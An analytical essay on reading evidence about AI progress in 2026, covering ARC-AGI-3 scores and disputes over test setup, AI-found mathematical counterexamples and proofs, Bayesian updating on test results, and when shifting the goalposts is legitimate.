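ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions, in which the player has to find out both the rules and the aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, an AI system gets

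> (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that finishes a level in twice as many actions therefore scores only 25%. A low score can mean that a system failed, but it can also mean that it succeeded slowly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Model keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
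| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Discussing the 7.8% score in July, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, AI would solve the whole test by the end of the year. Whether it did depends on the setup, so a bet on a score of 90% by December would have had one winner under the standard setup and another if models could keep their reasoning.

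#### What passing meant

OpenAI and the organisers argued about this in July. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to start thinking afresh each time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that software built for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, is off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair if the company reports them along with the cost. That seems a good rule. In an earlier experiment, software written by hand for one game raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on that game to 97.1%, but the model then scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. Keeping one's own notes and thoughts, by contrast, is a general ability that people use in every game.

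GPT-6 Astra's play also suggests that it was doing roughly what Chollet had wanted to test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The whole run cost about $19,000 when the model could keep its reasoning, and $26,000 when it couldn't.

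The earlier jump to 30.2% is open to doubt. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games, and that it did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

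Several people had used low scores on these tests as evidence that AGI was not close. Marcus cited poor results on ARC-AGI-2 in his reply to Alexander. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the tests, wrote that AGI still needed new ideas. It describes the series as a measure of the gap between current AI and AGI. If low scores show a wide gap, high scores must show that it has narrowed, even if it hasn't closed.

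The organisers keep finding new gaps, but AI has closed each one faster than the last. The first test lasted about five years, the second at most 16 months, and the third less than six months if models are allowed to keep their reasoning. Three tests are a very short trend, and the organisers deliberately chose tasks that AI did badly at the time. Still, someone who expects the next version to last many years needs a reason that didn't apply to the earlier ones.

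### Counterexamples and proofs

A narrower claim is easier to check. In July 2026 an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomials that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1939. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who said the result hadn't changed his view of what AI can do. Machines can check far more polynomials than people can, and finding one case that disproves a general statement is different from proving that one holds in every case. A month later Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

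The strong version of this view is that AI finds counterexamples but doesn't prove theorems, which would make nearly all of its results counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) covers the 300 open problems that mathematicians discuss most, where counterexamples made up a fifth of the results from AI and a quarter of those from people over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted counterexamples for 78 (21%) of the 372 problems on which OpenAI reported results in October.

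The most famous case, the Riemann hypothesis, supports the same conclusion. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. A single nontrivial zero off that line would have been a counterexample. The proof that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models found in November had to rule out such a zero in infinitely many possible places.

So the strong version is false. A weaker version, that AI is *better* at counterexamples than at proofs, is harder to test, because the share of counterexamples also depends on which problems people set. Suppose a company sets its model 4,000 statements to prove or refute, of which 3,600 are true and 400 are false. If the model proves 8% of the true ones and refutes 20% of the false ones, it produces 288 proofs and 80 counterexamples. Counterexamples are then only 22% of its results, even though its success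 rate is two and a half times as high on false statements as on true ones. OpenAI did set about 4,000 problems but, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), hasn't released data on which ones its model failed to solve.

djbinder's comparison with people partly deals with this, since both groups worked on prominent open problems. If AI had a special talent for counterexamples, its share should have been higher than theirs, and it was slightly lower. That is decent evidence against the weaker version, though someone would need the failures as well as the successes to be sure.

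A critic can still cite the other half of the August description and say that AI only applies known techniques. To make that claim testable too, the critic would have to say what counts as a new technique and have judges apply the same standard to AI and human proofs without knowing who wrote them.

### How far to move

Once a result is in, Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. Suppose we think an approach to AI has a 10% chance of being able to reach some goal. We also think it would pass a certain test 60% of the time if it can reach the goal and 10% of the time if it can't. Then

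> P(can, given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

Out of 100 such approaches, ten can reach the goal, and six of those pass the test. Of the 90 that can't, nine pass. So six of the 15 that pass can reach the goal.

Someone who started at 10% should therefore now put the probability of success at 40%, so failure is still somewhat more likely. If the approach then passes another test with the same odds, and the two results are independent, the probability rises to 80%. If the second test is nearly a copy of the first, the probability should hardly change.

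The result depends heavily on how often a system without the needed ability would pass:

| Passes if it can reach the goal | Passes if it can't | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |

In the middle row, the test is nearly useless whether AI passes or fails. The last row describes an easy test, where a pass is weak evidence and a failure is strong evidence. Marcus treats requests for pictures in roughly this way. His view can be consistent, but only if he expects AI to pass such tests quite often, so he can't also predict that AI will never pass them.

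Writing down both percentages before the test helps, because otherwise a sceptic can cite each failure as if the first row applied, then switch to the second row after a pass. An optimist can cheat too, by treating every pass as decisive and blaming every failure on the test.

### When the goal may change

Critics of AI are sometimes right to dismiss a task once AI can do it, though people who expect AI to succeed often complain that this moves the goalposts. Solving a task can show that it never needed the ability it was meant to test. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. But Deep Blue, which beat the world champion by fast search, could do nothing except play chess. It was reasonable to conclude that chess needs less general intelligence than Hofstadter had thought.

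A high score on the first ARC-AGI test is also poor evidence of general ability, because a model that can do nothing but solve ARC puzzles can get one. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest language models have. Researchers trained it from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, in about four hours on one chip, and it solved about 76% of a public set. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so the second test was harder to pass this way.

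This suggests that changing the goal is legitimate if the critic said beforehand that the task would prove little, or can now show from how the system works that it passed the task without the ability in question. The change is evasive if the critic's only reason for rejecting the task is that AI has done it. A critic who changes the goal should also name the next test before anyone has passed it, and reconsider what earlier failures at the old task showed.

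Under this rule, Marcus was entitled to set the image bet aside, because he had refused to join it in 2022 and wrote at the time that the general ability mattered, not particular requests. Vitor couldn't have set it aside, because he had said that solving the problem would take something close to general intelligence. But Marcus cited the low scores on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence, so he should now either count the high ones against his view or show that the systems got them without the ability he took the test to measure.

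Mathematicians who now say that their subject is about understanding, not solving problems, also pass. Bessis (2026) made a similar argument in April in *The fall of the theorem economy*, which opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, that the product of mathematics is understanding and "not theorems, by themselves". So when more than two dozen Fields medalists made this point in September 2026, after AI had started to solve famous problems, it was less of a convenient retreat than it might look. To turn the point into a claim about what AI can't do, somebody would still have to say how to measure understanding.

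Optimists change goals too, usually by counting a smaller achievement as the one they had promised. Alexander did this in 2022 when he accepted pictures of robots in place of pictures of people, and again when he described five good pictures as mastery.

In December 2024, Chollet set an end point for the ARC-AGI series when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Releasing new versions is therefore not evasion, because he said in advance that he would do so and when he would stop. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, might not fit this plan. Faisal reports that the organisers aim to release it in early 2027 and that it will require genuinely new ideas. If most people can't come up with such ideas either, a low score will no longer show that AI lacks something ordinary people have.
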